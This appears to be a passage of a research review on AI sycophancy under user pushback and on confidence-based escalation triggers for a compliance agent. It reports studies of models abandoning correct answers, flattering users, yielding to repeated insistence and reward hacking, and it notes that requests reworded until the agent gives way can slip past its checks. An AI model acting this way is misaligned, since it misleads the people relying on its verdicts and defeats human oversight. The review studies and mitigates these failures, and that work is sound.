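A model's susceptibility to stated opinions barely predicted its susceptibility to challenges. Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the two was −0.01, although the models ranked similarly across different opinions (0.82) and across different challenges (0.88). Claude Opus 5 hardly moved under a stated opinion, no matter how undecided it had been.

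Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the company's own testing, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's figures, Sonnet 5 is also less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 when the user simply challenges an answer, but more sycophantic when the user states an opinion. Anthropic may have measured something else, and Huang and Zhang ran most of the models, including these two, without visible reasoning. Still, a company that upgraded from Sonnet 4.6 because of the system card should test both kinds of objection.

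Pushback changed a model's verdict most often where its answers already varied. Huang and Zhang asked for each verdict 21 times without any pushback. A stated opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where at least four of the 21 answers had differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. Even on stories where all of Sonnet 5's answers had agreed, the opinion changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than the control did. In one of these stories, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then called it wrong after a single line of disagreement.

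When the models had to answer "yes" or "no", pushback tended to move them toward "no", whichever verdict "no" stood for. Answers shifted toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and objection, and toward "yes" in nine.

Longer arguments wear models down. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press a point over five messages, adapting to each reply. In 390 scenarios written to tempt models into sycophancy, the failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 and 27% for GPT-6 Astra to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One flattering sentence was enough to fail, and about a third of the failures were severe. The most common fault was giving way to insistence, distress or claims of status, which happened in a third of conversations on average. Of the failures that the judge model cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would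 have missed nearly all of them. (The researchers preferred scenarios that had already defeated another model, so these rates are too high for everyday use.)

### Does the objection name an answer?

"Are you sure?" and "No, the handbook covers this" are both objections, but only the second proposes an answer. Mixing the two can spoil a comparison, as Gupta and colleagues showed when they audited SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues.

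SycEval sends objections of four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to a fabricated citation, either before or after the model answers. On mathematics questions, it reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came first and 56.52% when it came afterwards. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. SycEval attributed the gap to timing, but at the two weakest strengths the wording also differed. The early objections named an answer, because the model had not yet given one to object to, while the late ones did not.

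Gupta and colleagues tested the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. In five tests on three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests, with models following the user less when the objection came first. The audit can't show how large SycEval's gap would have been without the confound, because SycEval tested different, proprietary models.

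The other confound is the formatting instruction, which SycEval puts in the objection. On 36 multiple-choice questions, moving the instruction from the objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B abandoned right answers by 19 percentage points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 8. The two versions of the instruction were worded differently, but the difference between the models was too large to attribute to chance. A company that tests its agent with "answer only allowed or not allowed" in the manager's message may get a different result after developers move that line to the system prompt.

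Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the user's stance from the answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways:

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
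| Gives a wrong answer, without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| Gives the right answer, without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |

(By Tran's check, at least 80% of the losses in the last row are artifacts of the scoring software, not real changes from right to wrong.)

Tran concludes that models change their answers because of the answer the user supplies, not the user's stance. This fits the corrections well. In every full-size test that Tran retained, across seven open models, objecting with the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. But it doesn't explain the losses well, because stance alone can evidently make a model abandon right answers. Qwen abandoned 71 after an objection with no answer in it, nearly as many as after a bare wrong answer.

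There is some evidence that a stated opinion and the question "Are you sure?" work through different parts of a model. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models and found a set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that carry a stated opinion. Disabling these heads removed much of the sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. A different set of heads suppressed the original answer when the model was asked "Are you sure?" A fix aimed at one kind of objection may therefore do little about the other.

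### The first answer, shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that two opposing errors explain why models can seem stubborn in one conversation and timid in the next (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*).

Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers measured its confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled to match accuracy. They then gave the model the question again, with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". They also included advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out. The model has no memory beyond the text in its prompt, so hiding the first answer removed its only record of that choice, which is impossible to do with people.

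Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The model changed its answer 13% of the time when that answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its answer, the rates were 39% and 85%.

When the model's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

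How often the model switched makes the error easier to see. Suppose it has confidence $p$ in its first answer, and an adviser who is right with probability $q$ picks the other one. The odds on the first answer should become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

which falls below even when $p < q$. The model should therefore switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. These are the levels of confidence at which Gemma, with its answer hidden, switched half the time:

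| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch below, by Bayes' rule | Gemma's actual switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is a coin, and the prompt said as much. Gemma still switched half the time when it had been 77% sure. (Some of that would have happened anyway, because the model also changed some hidden answers when it received no advice.)

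The two errors partly cancel when the model's first answer is visible. After contrary advice, the model's confidence in that answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. An agent's own answer normally stays visible in a conversation, so its confidence after an objection could look reasonable even though both errors are present. If a developer shortens the conversation history and this removes the answer, only the overreaction to the objection remains.

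Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also favored their own answers when they could see them. These are older models, and advice with a stated accuracy is more clear-cut than what a manager would write.

### Four signals, one objection

An escalation trigger uses only one confidence signal, and which one it uses matters more after an objection. On the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations, Tran recorded verbalized confidence, the average probability of the words in the answer, P(True), and the score from a probe trained only on the first answers. The last two columns give the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

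| Signal | Average change when the user objects with a wrong answer | Average change when the user objects with the right answer | Separates right from wrong: first answer | Separates right from wrong: after a wrong objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | −17 points | −15 points | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer's words | +2 | +9 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | −3 | +17 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
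| P(True) | −26 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's stated confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether the user was right or wrong, and it also fell when the user just asked again. A system that escalates when stated confidence is low would therefore have escalated more often as the conversation went on, whatever the user said. On average, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer barely changed, while accuracy fell from about 60% to 45%. The probe's score rose when the model kept a wrong answer, so here it was a better indicator of whether the model had kept its answer than of whether the answer was correct.

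P(True) did best, falling by an average of 85 points when the model dropped a right answer for the user's wrong one. A drop that large is enough to take almost any case below a threshold.

These patterns don't hold consistently across models. Verbalized confidence rose in Phi-4 after the same messages, and the probe result held up under a stricter check in only two of six models. Most of the study was also exploratory. Tran had predicted that verbalized confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. The more general finding is that the signals disagree, so a threshold set for one can't be reused for another.

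Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, propose measuring calibration separately at each turn of a conversation. Their measure applies the usual expected calibration error to the answers given at turn $T$ only:

$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_k \frac{n_{Tk}}{N_T}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_{Tk} - \text{confidence}_{Tk}\right|$$

$N_T$ is the number of answers at that turn, and $n_{Tk}$ is the number of those answers in confidence band $k$. Pooling all the turns can hide poor calibration at the second turn when the first is well calibrated.

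When confidence was measured by the probability of the answer's words, the error in Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose by 10 to 20 points on three question sets after a persuasive message, because the model became overconfident. In an average of 24% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These are the worst cases for an escalation trigger, because it would be more likely to let the new, wrong verdict through than the original, right one.

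The researchers' remedy, MTCal, trains a probe on every turn of such conversations. The developers first sort the answers from each turn into bands by their original confidence and work out what share of each band is right. The probe then learns to output that share for every answer in the band. These are the calibration errors on trivia questions with Llama:

| Signal | First answer | After persuasion |
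|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 6% | 26% |
| Verbalized confidence | 22% | 42% |
| P(True) | 23% | 32% |
| MTCal | 5% | 2% |

MTCal's error after persuasion is very low, but training the probe requires disputed conversations with known right answers. A company would have to collect arguments between managers and the agent, then have Compliance rule on each one. The probe also learns only from the kinds of pushback in its training data, so its score might be wrong after other kinds.

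Persuasion can raise or lower calibration error, depending on the messages. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, Zhang and colleagues found that persuasion raised the calibration error of verbalized confidence from 44% to 58%, while Tran found that it lowered the error from 50% to 38%. Tran doesn't count the drop as an improvement, because stated confidence stayed about 30 points below accuracy.

### When does yielding raise accuracy?

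A model that never changes its answer when users push back can't correct its mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) derives a simple condition for when pushback does more good than harm.

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of questions right at first. After pushback, it abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. It gains $(1-a)c$ and loses $ak$, so the change in accuracy is

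$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak = c - a(c+k)$$

which is positive when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

The more accurate a model is before pushback, the more right answers it can abandon. If it abandons right answers and corrects wrong ones at the same rate, pushback lowers its overall accuracy whenever it starts above 50%.

Lee tested this on four small open models by answering every reply to a multiple-choice question with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the model was right. The length of the reply that the model could write before its final answer made a large difference. Qwen3-4B, which was right on about 66% of one set of exam questions, did as follows:

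| Reply limit | Right answers abandoned ($k$) | Wrong answers corrected ($c$) | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 points |

When the model had room to work through the question again, it abandoned somewhat more right answers and corrected far more wrong ones. Only the increase in corrections is too large to be chance. A benchmark that requires an immediate answer would miss most of those corrections.

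The condition gives a very different result for Tran's trivia questions. An objection that didn't suggest an answer led Qwen2.5-7B to correct 15% of its errors and abandon 60% of its right answers, so the break-even accuracy was only 20%. The model was initially right about 60% of the time, so the objection did far more harm than good. Much of the difference may arise because a second attempt often helps on exam questions, whereas a model either remembers a piece of trivia or doesn't.

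Huang and Zhang found that, on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70–91% under four of the six civil objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working reached the correct verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly yielded without recalculating, and when the user stated the opposite verdict, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Measuring only how often the models changed their answers would make both look sycophantic.

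For the gift, the equivalent of recalculating is rereading both documents for something that settles which one governs. An agent that changes its verdict after the manager objects should be able to point to a clause or date it had overlooked. But a written argument doesn't prove that an answer is right. Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with an error in it, which made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to give up the wrong answer when challenged.

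High initial confidence only partly protected right answers from pushback. In the longer replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. All of Lee's models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they had to choose an answer because they could not escalate.

### How far should one objection move the agent?

Suppose the hospital is a public body and the two rules conflict. The agent is 80% sure that the anti-bribery policy governs. The manager replies that the handbook does.

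How much this should matter depends on when managers say it. Suppose they say it 60% of the time when the agent is right, because they want the gift approved, and 90% of the time when the agent is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.60}{0.80 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.48}{0.66} \approx 0.73$$

The agent's confidence should fall from 80% to about 73%. With a threshold of 0.75, it should escalate.

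The manager is still probably wrong, so yielding would be a mistake. If an error is as bad as four referrals, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss is 0.27 × 4 = 1.09 referrals for keeping the verdict, 0.73 × 4 = 2.91 for adopting the manager's reading, and 1 for asking a person.

A sycophantic agent might instead agree with the manager and report 90% confidence that the handbook governs, when the true chance is 27%. Because 90% is above the 75% threshold, the trigger works as designed and lets the agent approve the gift. It doesn't detect that the agent has changed its verdict and is now confident in the new one. Comparing the new verdict with one recorded before the argument would reveal the change.

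An agent that overreacts has a milder problem. If it moved 2.58 times as far as it should, as Gemma did, its confidence would fall to about 61%, and it would correctly escalate. It would escalate unnecessarily only if it started out more confident. If it started at 87%, the objection should lower its confidence to 82%, which is high enough to act, but overreacting would lower it to 73% and the agent would escalate.

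The 60% and 90% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The objection lowers the agent's confidence from 80% to below 75% only if managers are less than three-quarters as likely to object when the agent is right as when it is wrong. If managers who want a gift approved object 90% of the time either way, the objection carries no information and confidence should stay at 80%. A company could estimate the two rates from disputes that Compliance has settled.

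A lack of objection is also evidence. On the same figures, the agent's confidence should rise to 0.32/0.34, or about 94%, when the manager accepts the verdict. An agent that loses confidence at every objection but gains none from acceptance will be underconfident on average.

Lee challenged every answer, but managers object more often when the agent is wrong. Lee's condition should therefore be applied to the agent's accuracy on disputed verdicts, which by the same calculation is 73% in this example, instead of its overall accuracy of 80%. With a break-even accuracy of 76%, like that of Qwen3-4B in its longer replies, reconsidering would lower accuracy if managers disputed every verdict but raise it if they disputed only the ones in this example.

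### Insistence and new evidence

If the manager repeats the objection, the agent's confidence should barely change, because someone who has already said that the handbook governs will probably say it again whether or not it does. If the agent treated every repetition as new evidence, its confidence that the handbook does not govern would fall from 73% to 64%, then 54%, then 44%. After the seventh message, it would be 81% sure that the handbook governs and would approve the gift. Pulipaka and colleagues' five-message conversations suggest that models do yield to repetition in this way, though probably not by doing this calculation.

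Ignoring evidence that a policy has been superseded would be as much of an error as yielding to the seventh repetition. Suppose the manager attaches a notice from the board withdrawing the gift rules in the anti-bribery policy. If such a notice would turn up in half of the cases where the handbook governs, and in only 1% of the cases where it doesn't (because someone forged or misread it), the agent's confidence that the anti-bribery policy governs should fall from 73% to about 5%. The agent should then change its verdict in favor of the handbook and act.

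Current models seem to update on evidence like this. In Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios, none of the eight models broke the rule that requires changing position when new facts warrant it, though the researchers regard those scenarios mainly as a check on their scoring.

The greater danger is that an agent accepts a document because it contains an answer. Tran took errors that remained after the question was repeated and added one retrieved sentence to the conversation. Sentences that contained the right answer fixed 67–76% of the errors. Sentences without it fixed at most 12%, and in some tests they led the model to abandon up to 70% of its right answers. A notice about a different policy could mislead the agent in the same way. The agent should look for the notice in the company's own records. If it can't find it there, it has only another assertion from the manager and should refer the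 case to a person.

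## What makes the trigger steadier, and at what cost?

A company can't stop managers from rewording requests or arguing with the agent, but it can change how the agent reaches a verdict and what makes it escalate. Most changes researchers have tried protect the agent from only one kind of influence.

### Asking in several wordings

The agent's software can put the same question to the model in several forms, with the options in different orders, and combine the answers. Suppose the rules clearly forbid a gift, but any one wording has a 9% chance of producing the wrong verdict. (Moving an exception changed DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts about that often.) If five wordings go wrong independently, the chance that at least three of them do is

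$$\binom{5}{3}(0.09)^3(0.91)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.09)^4(0.91) + (0.09)^5 \approx 0.006$$

A majority vote is therefore wrong about 0.6% of the time. All five wordings give the right verdict only 62% of the time (0.91⁵), so an agent that escalates whenever the verdicts differ sends about 38% of these clear cases to a person.

Independence is doubtful, because all five wordings describe the same case to the same model. Suppose instead that 82% of clear cases never flip and the other 18% flip half the time. The average is still 9%, but a majority vote no longer helps:

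| Rule | Independent flips: wrong / referred | Clustered flips: wrong / referred |
|---|---|---|
| Use one wording | 9% / 0% | 9% / 0% |
| Follow the majority of five | 0.6% / 0% | 9% / 0% |
| Act if at least four agree | 0.03% / 7% | 3% / 11% |
| Act only if all five agree | under 0.001% / 38% | 0.6% / 17% |

If one error is as bad as four referrals, the majority rule's loss is equivalent to 0.03 referrals per case when flips are independent, and the unanimity rule's loss is equivalent to 0.38. When flips cluster, the loss is 0.36 for the majority rule and 0.19 for the unanimity rule. The better rule depends on how much the flips cluster, and a company can find that out only by testing its own cases.

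In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) had seven models that read both images and text judge whether content was safe, using 15 rewordings of the instruction on two benchmarks. For every model on both benchmarks, the 10% of inputs whose scores varied most across rewordings had more wrong verdicts than the 10% whose scores varied least. Part of that link is built in, because an input judged both safe and unsafe must be judged wrongly at least once.

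The average of the 15 scores beat even the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, on a measure that heavily penalizes confident errors. Averaging three wordings typically gave 60% of the improvement over one wording, and averaging five gave 76%.

Averaging helps least in borderline cases, where the mean confidence is close to the threshold. In the earlier invented example, confidence had a standard deviation of 0.06 across wordings. Averaging the confidence from five independent wordings would cut that to 0.06/√5 ≈ 0.027. With a mean of 0.82 and a threshold of 0.75, the chance that two employees get different treatment would fall from 21% to about 1%. With a mean of 0.76, that chance would fall only from 49% to 46%.

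Disagreement between wordings was also a weaker reason to escalate than an average score near 50%. When Weng, Li and Martin ranked cases by how much a model should doubt its verdict, the average score's closeness to 50% gave the best ranking in 11 of 14 combinations, and the spread between wordings gave the best in two. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which measures agreement across five forms of a question about cause and effect, warns that this measure's reliability depends on the model and the dataset.

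Using several wordings of a question need not take more samples than repeating one wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 1,000 trivia questions and measured how widely its sampled answers differed in meaning. With 12 samples of a single wording, this spread separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.835, where 0.5 is chance. Six samples, one from each of six paraphrases, scored 0.849, and 12 samples across four paraphrases scored 0.874. Paraphrasing made the confidence signal more informative without reducing accuracy, while raising the temperature also made it more informative but reduced accuracy.

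Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, though the score measures separation. They also found that the chat version of Llama 2 gained several points from paraphrasing, while the version without chat training gained almost nothing. They tested old models on factual questions, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much paraphrasing would help a current agent reading policies.

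Asking the same question in several wordings can't correct an error that every wording shares. If the model overlooks the anti-bribery policy, it will do so in all five versions, and if each version includes the manager's opinion, all five answers may favor the manager's view. A paraphrase can also change what a rule requires, so having a developer write and check a few versions in advance is safer than having a model improvise them for each request.

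### Judging without the user's view

It would be cheaper to tell the agent to disregard the manager's opinion, but models are bad at ignoring what they have read. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, had two models make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the text omitted the person's race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two, in log-odds. (A distance of 1.34 would take a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.)

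| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from what the model would have decided blind.

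A fresh copy of the model that never receives the information avoids the problem. Christian and Mazor let models consult such a copy, but even when told to ignore race and gender or answer as if they didn't know them, the models consulted it in only 8–35% of cases. Qwen also usually left pronouns that revealed the person's gender in what it sent to the copy. It is therefore better for ordinary software to control what the copy receives. Christian and Mazor also tested user opinions and report that models became far less sycophantic once they had the blind copy's answer, although they sometimes overrode it in the user's favor.

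For the hospital gift, the software could send a separate model the two policies, the price, and the company's record of who funds and runs the hospital, then save that model's verdict before the agent talks to the manager. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses this order to measure sycophancy, comparing a model's independent judgment with its later reply to the user. A company could escalate the case whenever the agent's verdict differs from the saved one and the manager has supplied no new fact to explain the difference.

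Blinding the agent to a manager's objection discards any evidence the objection gives that the agent is wrong. The agent loses more this way when managers object mainly to its mistakes than when they object to everything. In the earlier example, an objection should lower the agent's confidence only from 80% to 73%, and an agent that never learned of it would lose 0.09 referrals compared with asking a person. But suppose managers object 90% of the time when the agent is wrong and only 20% of the time when it is right. An objection should then lower confidence to 47%, and an agent that acted anyway would lose 1.12 referrals compared with asking.

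Managers may also know facts that the company's records lack, such as a recent sale of the hospital to the city. A second model could pass on those facts and leave out the manager's opinion, which would be similar to the question-rewriting remedy that Dubois and colleagues tested.

The manager can still choose which facts to include. A message that mentions the private trust but omits the public funding contains no opinion, yet it favors one verdict. The blind model also remains sensitive to its assigned role and the wording of the rules.

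### Learning where to put the threshold

A company that has kept its past rulings can use them to learn which of a model's verdicts to trust. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, the content-moderation study mentioned earlier, a language model gives one of four codes when asked whether a post breaks a rule: yes, no, not enough evidence, or the definition doesn't settle the case. A simple statistical model then combines that code with token probabilities and the confidence the language model states to predict whether the verdict is right.

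The researchers compared this with single signals, such as the gap in probability between the two likeliest answers. These are results for two of the nine models they tested. The numbers of errors caught follow from the reported F1 scores:

| | Probability gap: referred / errors caught | Combined signals: referred / errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text posts (150 errors) | 331 / 117 | 148 / 105 |
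| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos (45 errors) | 90 / 30 | 20 / 8 |

At the four-to-one cost ratio, combining signals would cut the total cost for the text posts from the equivalent of 463 referrals to 328, but raise it for the videos from 150 to 168. The study's dollar figures are too favorable because its formula credits each caught error twice. The formula gives a total of $38 for GPT-4o-mini on text, but the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80 at the study's stated prices.

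The code for an unsettled definition may be more useful for rule conflicts than the combined score. It lets the software send gaps in the policy to whoever maintains it, and cases with missing evidence to a senior reviewer. But models rarely used the two inconclusive codes, which together made up less than 5% of the data. The method also needs about 3,500 labelled examples for the text posts and 800 for the videos, and few companies will have that many rulings on rule conflicts.

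Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer something stronger, a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Their models predict which of two texts people will prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones, and the system declines to judge if the last model is also unsure. For a confidence score $c$ and threshold $\lambda$, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

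where $\alpha$ is the highest rate of disagreement the user will accept. To find $\lambda$, the method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it takes the labelled cases above the threshold and calculates the highest true rate of disagreement that they plausibly allow. It stops before that rate exceeds $\alpha$. The guarantee itself can fail, with a probability the user also chooses.

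Jung and colleagues tested the system on summaries, using 500 labelled cases, a target of 90% agreement and an allowed 10% chance of missing that target. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but it judged only 56% of the cases. GPT-4 with a threshold simply set at 0.90 judged 90% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of splits. People also disagreed more on the cases that the system declined, which is encouraging for questions of interpretation.

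The guarantee needs less data than the combined score, but it still needs dozens of rulings. Even if the verdict matches all $n$ rulings above the threshold, the method can guarantee agreement of $1-\alpha$ with 90% assurance only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.1$. That takes at least 45 rulings for 95% agreement and 114 for 98%.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by choosing thresholds on the output of some chatbots and applying them to the output of others. They still met the target more than 90% of the time. Weng, Li and Martin found that thresholds with no guarantee transferred less well. Several that they set to wrongly flag 5% of safe content on one benchmark wrongly flagged 16–20% on the other, even when they had calibrated the scores.

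*LoMASA*'s thresholds and the multi-turn calibration method described earlier depend on the same resemblance between past and future. A new policy template could break it, and so could a manager who rewords a refused request until the agent accepts it. The requests that get through would then include many that the manager had, in effect, selected for fooling the agent. (Fine-tuning on worked cost calculations doesn't help here, because it leaves the confidence estimate as it was.)

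### Training the model to be consistent

Developers who can retrain a model can try to remove the sensitivity itself. Consistency training gives the model pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail and rewards it for treating them alike. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs ordinary questions with versions in which the user prefers a wrong answer. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses similar pairs and takes the model's behavior on the neutral question as the target.

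*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods on two small open models. They match the model's output, its internal activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the answer the user hinted at. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The best method removed nearly all of this behavior in Llama 3.1 8B.

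Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which is unsurprising because a model can satisfy the training perfectly by ignoring every hint. The researchers tried to preserve the influence of correct hints by changing one method's training targets, but this mostly weakened the method's effect on wrong hints too. A manager who correctly says that the anti-bribery policy applies would therefore have less influence on such an agent, as would a manager who is wrong.

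The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. The researchers put the hint before the question during training, and the effect weakened when the hint came after the answer options. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. In a deployed agent, the manager's message normally comes after the rules, so a developer should train and test with the message there.

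*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training methods that reliably reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, also consistently increased sycophancy.

The same approach could use pairs of reworded policies instead of user hints. The results for correct hints suggest a risk here too. A model rewarded for treating "must not" and "are prohibited from" as equivalent might also learn to treat "must not" and "should avoid" as equivalent. The training pairs would also need to include real rule changes, where the correct verdicts differ.

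### Escalating on the conflict itself

The trigger could depend on conflicts between rules instead of the model's confidence. The agent would list the rules that apply to a request and the outcome each one prescribes, and ordinary code would escalate whenever two of those outcomes differ and no stated priority settles which rule governs. In the gift example, the case would go to a person even if the model were 95% sure that the anti-bribery policy governs. The drawback is that people would also have to review conflicts the model would have resolved correctly. Models also miss some conflicts and report false ones, as the detection experiments showed.

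Under the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues, an agent that escalates a case instead of deciding it can record the reason as "policy conflict", "insufficient evidence" or "authority boundary". A company could send policy conflicts to whoever owns the policies and count how often each pair of rules causes one. If the same two rules cause 40 referrals a month, deciding which one takes priority would eliminate all 40. The label's reliability depends on the model that chooses it, and the protocol leaves the company to calibrate confidence scores.

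Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) go further and turn the policies into executable rules in *PolicyGuard: From Organizational Policies to Neuro-Symbolic Compliance Review Engines*. (Their system shares only its name with the paper by Kang, Yu and Hwang.) A model rewrites each policy as a logical formula built from simple statements, and turns each statement into a true-or-false question. The model then answers those questions from the text of each contract, and a conventional program applies the formula to the answers.

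The gift rules might look like this:

- Handbook: if a manager approves a client gift of at most $250, it is allowed.
- Anti-bribery policy: if a gift above $100 goes to staff of a public body without approval from Compliance, it is not allowed.

A program can work out from these formulas alone that the rules conflict for gifts of more than $100 and up to $250 to staff of a public body. The company can then decide which rule takes priority before anyone requests such a gift.

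The researchers tested their system on 95 company guidelines and five confidentiality agreements, for a total of 475 decisions. With GPT-4.1, the system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 76% for asking the model directly. Its F1 score for finding violations was 73.7%, while no prompting method exceeded 43%. Giving the model the original policy and a clearer restatement of the rule, without a logic program, raised its accuracy to 84.4%, nearly half of the full system's gain.

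In ten runs at temperature zero, 97% of the system's decisions were identical every time. All ten runs used the same text, so this figure measures consistency across reruns, not sensitivity to wording.

Wording can still affect the answers to the true-or-false questions. If the model classifies the hospital as a public body under one phrasing and a private one under another, the program will apply the formula correctly to either answer, but the decision may change. This risk grows with the number of answers a decision depends on. If three answers each have an independent 97% chance of staying the same after a rewording, the chance that all three stay the same is about 91%.

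Translating the policy into formulas is also sensitive to wording, but it happens once per revision instead of once per request, so a lawyer can check the result. The main drawback is that the lawyer has to check it again whenever the policy changes. A company could limit the remaining instability by allowing "unclear" as an answer and escalating whenever an unclear fact would change the outcome.

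### A test before deployment

Karmakar and Chatterjee note that most benchmark software uses one fixed prompt for each task, so readers can't tell from a published score how an agent responds to rewording. A company can test this itself with about 200 past requests that Compliance has ruled on, including some where rules conflict. It should run each request through the complete agent and record the verdict, the confidence and whether the agent acted or escalated.

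| What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs) | The decision stays the same, and any change is rerun noise |
| Three rewordings of the rules or question, one with the options reordered | The decision stays the same |
| The manager adds a right or wrong opinion, before or after the rules | The decision stays the same unless the message contains a new fact or the manager's objections are known to be informative |
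| A rule really changes, such as the $100 limit rising to $200 | Decisions change for the affected requests and no others |

This takes 11 runs per request, or 2,200 in total. Someone who knows the policies should first confirm that the rewordings preserve their meaning. To calculate the excess flip rate, the company should compare one run under the new wording with one run under the original, not with the majority result of several runs. Weng, Feng and Xie estimate that 200 requests are enough to detect an excess of five percentage points but not three.

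The company should oversample requests near the threshold and report their results separately. Suppose these requests make up 10% of real requests and their treatment changes 40% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The overall rate is then 5.8%, but a sample with equal numbers of both would show 21%.

The company should choose the threshold using one part of the sample and check it on another, preferably requests from a department whose staff write differently. It should count flips between "allowed" and "not allowed" separately from flips between acting and escalating, because only the first kind lets the agent carry out opposite decisions on the same facts without a person seeing either.
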